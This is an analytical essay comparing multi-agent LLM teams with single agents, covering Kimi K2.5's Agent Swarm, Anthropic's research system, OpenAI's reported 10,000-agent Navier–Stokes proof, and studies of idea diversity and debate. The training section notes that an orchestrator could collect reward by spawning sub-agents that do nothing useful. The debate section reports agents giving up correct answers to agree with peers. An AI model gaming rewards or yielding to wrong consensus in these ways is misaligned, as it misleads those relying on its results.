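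The team also used more tokens. Anthropic estimates that teams use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat and nearly four times as many as a single agent. Its engineers found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. They concluded that teams do better mostly because they can put enough tokens into a task.

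If that is right, sub-agents help mainly by getting around the limits on one agent, and the content of their messages matters less. But a correlation with token use can't establish this. The missing comparison is with a single agent that clears its context when full and keeps working.

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) includes such a comparison. Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and its "Agent Swarm" mode has an orchestrator that creates sub-agents as it needs them. These are the BrowseComp results:

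| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One agent | 60.6% |
| One agent that discards its history when the window overflows | 74.9% |
| Agent Swarm | 78.4% |

Moonshot reports a 17.8-point gain for the swarm over the single agent, but one agent could get 14.3 of those points, about 80%, by discarding its accumulated history and continuing. Context management also raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 37.0% to 57.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 51.4% to 67.6%. Most of the swarm's gain on this benchmark therefore comes from having more room in context rather than from teamwork.

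The swarm still leads by 3.5 points. Moonshot attributes this to "context sharding", in which each sub-agent keeps its own working notes and passes on only the relevant results. An agent that clears its history loses those results along with everything else. That is plausible, but the report doesn't give the total tokens for each method, so the swarm may lead because it used more of them.

The swarm also beat the single agent on WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts from many sources, by 79.0% to 72.7%. It scored 58.3% to the single agent's 41.6% on Moonshot's own test, which Moonshot designed to reward splitting up work, with tasks such as reading more than 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words. Neither comparison includes a single agent that clears its history, so part of these gains may also come from the extra context space that multiple agents provide.

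Anthropic's engineers warn that agent teams work badly for some tasks, especially those in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. They say this includes most coding. The 260-configuration study also found that how well teams work depends on the task. But the engineers drew an analogy with human societies and expected teams to become more important once models are intelligent enough, which is the opposite of capability saturation.

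### Work done at the same time

Several agents can work in parallel, which a single trace can't do. In Moonshot's tests on WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as one agent, and its advantage grew as the target score rose from 30% to 70%. The single agent's time roughly quadrupled over that range, while the swarm reached 70% in less time than the single agent took to reach 30%.

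Kimi advertises up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and its successor, K2.6, allows 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Even with that many sub-agents, the speed-up can be as small as 4.5 times, because some work, such as planning and combining results, always has to happen in sequence. If that work takes a fifth of a single agent's time, no number of sub-agents can make the task more than five times as fast.

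Moonshot measures time in "critical steps". If stage $t$ takes the orchestrator $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps and sub-agent $i$ takes $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$, then

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right).$$

Of the sub-agents in each stage, only the slowest adds to the critical-step count. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage has 31 critical steps but 53 steps in total. With 100 sub-agents that each need 30 steps, the stage still has 31 critical steps but 3,001 in total. Moonshot reports that the swarm beats the history-clearing agent with far fewer critical steps. This is good evidence that the swarm saves time, but not that it saves money.

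K2.5 needed training to use its sub-agents well. Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents fixed, because a wrong final answer doesn't reveal which agent made the mistake. The reward was

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}},$$

where $r_{\text{perf}}$ measures success on the task, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating sub-agents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards sub-agents for completing their assignments. Without the parallel bonus, training could settle into "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything itself. Without the finishing bonus, the orchestrator could collect reward by creating sub-agents that did nothing useful. Moonshot reduced both weights to zero over the course of training, so that only success counted in the end.

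The need for a bonus suggests that a reasoning model doesn't readily learn to delegate without one, even on tasks where delegating would help. This may partly explain poor results from untrained teams, just as a lack of practice in reading other agents' answers may explain poor debates.

Communication in Kimi's agent swarm is limited. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes an orchestrator that assigns each sub-agent a role. In one example, 100 sub-agents search in parallel for the top three YouTube creators in each of 100 subjects. They report their results to the orchestrator, so this is more than sampling and selecting, but they don't debate the results with one another. Anthropic's research system works in much the same way.

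### Ten thousand agents on one proof

In September 2026, OpenAI used a much larger team to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, in which speeds grow without bound in a finite time, even though the fluid starts at rest and the force on it is smooth. The proof checker Lean has verified the result, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also reported.

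OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet, and write to other agents in their own group. The work went as follows:

1. On September 1, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, some groups looked for a proof that the motion stays smooth and others for a breakdown.
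2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity and with no outside force, in about 50 hours.
3. OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It also switched them to a newer version of the model when one became available.
4. The company encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts.
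5. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such prompts found the proof on September 5, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean.

The agents therefore did communicate, and people directed part of the exchange by deciding where to send agents and when to pass on results. OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens for Navier–Stokes, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. Agents presumably wrote most of this text while working between messages.

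One trace could not have done this much work in the same time. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years at the same speed. The figure is lower if some agents joined late, but the wait would still be far too long.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) estimates that the 300 billion output tokens for all the attempted problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million at that price, though the internal model's real cost is unknown.

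OpenAI's announcement leaves out how agents within a group divided the work and what they wrote to one another. It also includes no attempt by a single agent, and no run in which thousands of agents worked separately with the same number of tokens. The run with nearly 100 agents isn't a valid comparison because it was on a different problem. During the Navier–Stokes effort, the number of agents, the model and the information in the prompts all changed. The result shows what a large team can achieve, but not how much communication contributed.

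An invented example shows why communication could matter more here than in a debate over a school maths problem. Suppose that a proof needs five steps in order, and an agent has a 10% chance of finding each one in a day. Agents who work separately for five days, with one attempt at each step, succeed with probability $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. Among 10,000 such agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is

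$$1-(1-0.00001)^{10000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

If instead every agent can read the steps that others have found, 100 agents are almost certain to finish in five days, because the chance that all 100 miss a given step is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%. Voting on complete answers discards partial progress that other agents could build on if it were shared in messages.

The example assumes that agents can recognise a correct step when they read one. In mathematics a checker could help with this, although OpenAI mentions Lean only for verifying the finished proof. One agent that kept trying would also succeed, after about 50 days on average, because it can build on its own earlier steps. Sharing results thus lets a team make the same progress as a single long trace in much less time.

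How OpenAI's effort began is also disputed. OpenAI started after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Willison, the two had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and Codex heavily. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, but can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Any such improvement would also have been available to a single agent running on the same model.

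### A fresh reading of the problem

A separate agent can also start without the mistakes already in a trace. Anthropic's engineers list this among the benefits of sub-agents, since separate prompts and searches make the result depend less on any one early choice. Similarly, some of OpenAI's groups looked for smooth motion and others for a breakdown, so one wrong initial guess couldn't mislead every agent.

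Neither company measured the advantage of a fresh start separately. Agents don't need to communicate to get it, because every sample in an ordinary vote starts afresh. An agent that clears its history also gets a partly fresh start, so some of K2.5's 14.3-point gain on BrowseComp may have come from dropping false leads and the rest from having more room in its context.

Kimi claims that the swarm "avoids groupthink structurally". Sub-agents that never read one another's work can't pass errors to one another, but they can still make the same error independently because they run on the same model. A misleading instruction from the orchestrator could also lead them all into the same error.

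### Variety from many agents or from one

Starting afresh is a disadvantage when the aim is to produce many different ideas. Kimi's help page describes 20 sub-agents that independently continue the novel *The Three-Body Problem*, each in a different literary style, such as Kafka's or Virginia Woolf's. The user gets 20 versions to compare. But the variety may come from the 20 different instructions, which one agent could have followed in turn.

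*Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity* (Encheng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a multi-agent system given the same prompts, on tasks that call for many different ideas. The single agent's ideas were consistently more diverse in meaning. Diversity was highest when one agent wrote several answers in a single response, and the answers were no less logically valid.

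They attribute the result to what each agent can see. If a model produces one idea half the time, ten parallel agents will produce it five times on average. A single agent writing a list can see that the idea is already there and move on to another. Dependence on earlier text makes a trace poor at catching its own errors, but it helps when the task is to generate different ideas.

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that alignment, the training that makes a model follow people's wishes, narrows the range of the model's ideas without a matching gain in quality. Single models still produce a good deal of variety, and the paper concludes that the main challenge for a team of agents is to preserve it.

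Teams do better in other studies. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) reports that groups of language models beat both single agents and human teams on six problem-solving tasks. Across 4,541 ideas from model teams and 341 from human teams, the model teams led by 1.5 standard deviations, a large margin. Both kinds of team had more creative ideas when their conversations ranged widely instead of staying on one theme.

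The results may not conflict, because diversity is measured across a set of ideas, while creativity can be judged one idea at a time. A team that discusses one proposal for several rounds might improve it while producing fewer different proposals.

Some reported gains are also measured against a weaker baseline. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated science, describes a simulated research community that scored 5.24 for novelty, against 4.94 for AI Scientist, a single-agent system. The two systems differ, so the gain of 0.30 may come from prompts or other design choices as much as from discussion. The survey also cites a study in which three rounds of critique and revision were often enough, with diminishing returns after that. Encheng and colleagues' comparison is the best guide to the effect of adding agents because they kept the prompts the same.

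### Knowledge held by a different model

A model can't recall a fact it never learned, however long it reasons. A tool or another model with different training may supply the fact. The second model's value depends on whether the team can identify which model's answer is correct.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker Llama 3.1-8B, and Mistral-7B, the weakest of the three. Like Choi and colleagues, they compared a majority vote on the opening answers, here from three agents, with a vote after two rounds of debate. Each test used 100 questions and five repetitions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the vote before debate first and the vote after it second:

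| Team | Common sense | Exam questions (MMLU) | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

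A weak debater could harm a stronger majority. Debate lowered the accuracy of two Llamas and a Mistral by an average of 7.7 points, compared with 3.9 for three Llamas. On the exam questions, the mixed team finished at 43.6%, while a single Llama scored 55.6%. A team of two GPTs and a Mistral lost much less, 1.5 points on average, which is within the margin of error.

Wynn and colleagues found that agents often gave up right answers after reading their peers' reasoning and tended to agree when they should have challenged a mistake. Across all the teams they tested, debate lowered scores by an average of 2.0 points for teams of different models and 2.5 points for teams of identical models, so mixing models wasn't the only cause of the decline.

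Debate also helped some mixed teams. A team of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llamas gained 3.0 points on the exam questions and 4.4 on school maths, presumably because the Llamas switched to GPT-4o-mini's correct answers more often than it switched to their wrong ones. Even so, the team scored only 68.0% on the exam questions, far below the 82.6% that GPT-4o-mini scored alone, and using GPT-4o-mini alone would also have been cheaper.

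These models don't write long reasoning traces, so the losses may not occur in teams of reasoning models, which change their answers less often. But Ferreira and colleagues did include reasoning models, and voting still worked slightly better than debate in their mixed teams. Debate may be more useful when a program checks the debaters' quotations, as in Chen and colleagues' protocol, because the judge then has a reason to prefer one model's knowledge over another's.

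Anthropic's research system also mixes a stronger model with weaker ones, but for a different purpose. The Sonnet sub-agents search for documents and condense them for Opus, which decides what to use in the final report. The sub-agents' conclusions don't count as votes, so Opus doesn't have to adopt them.
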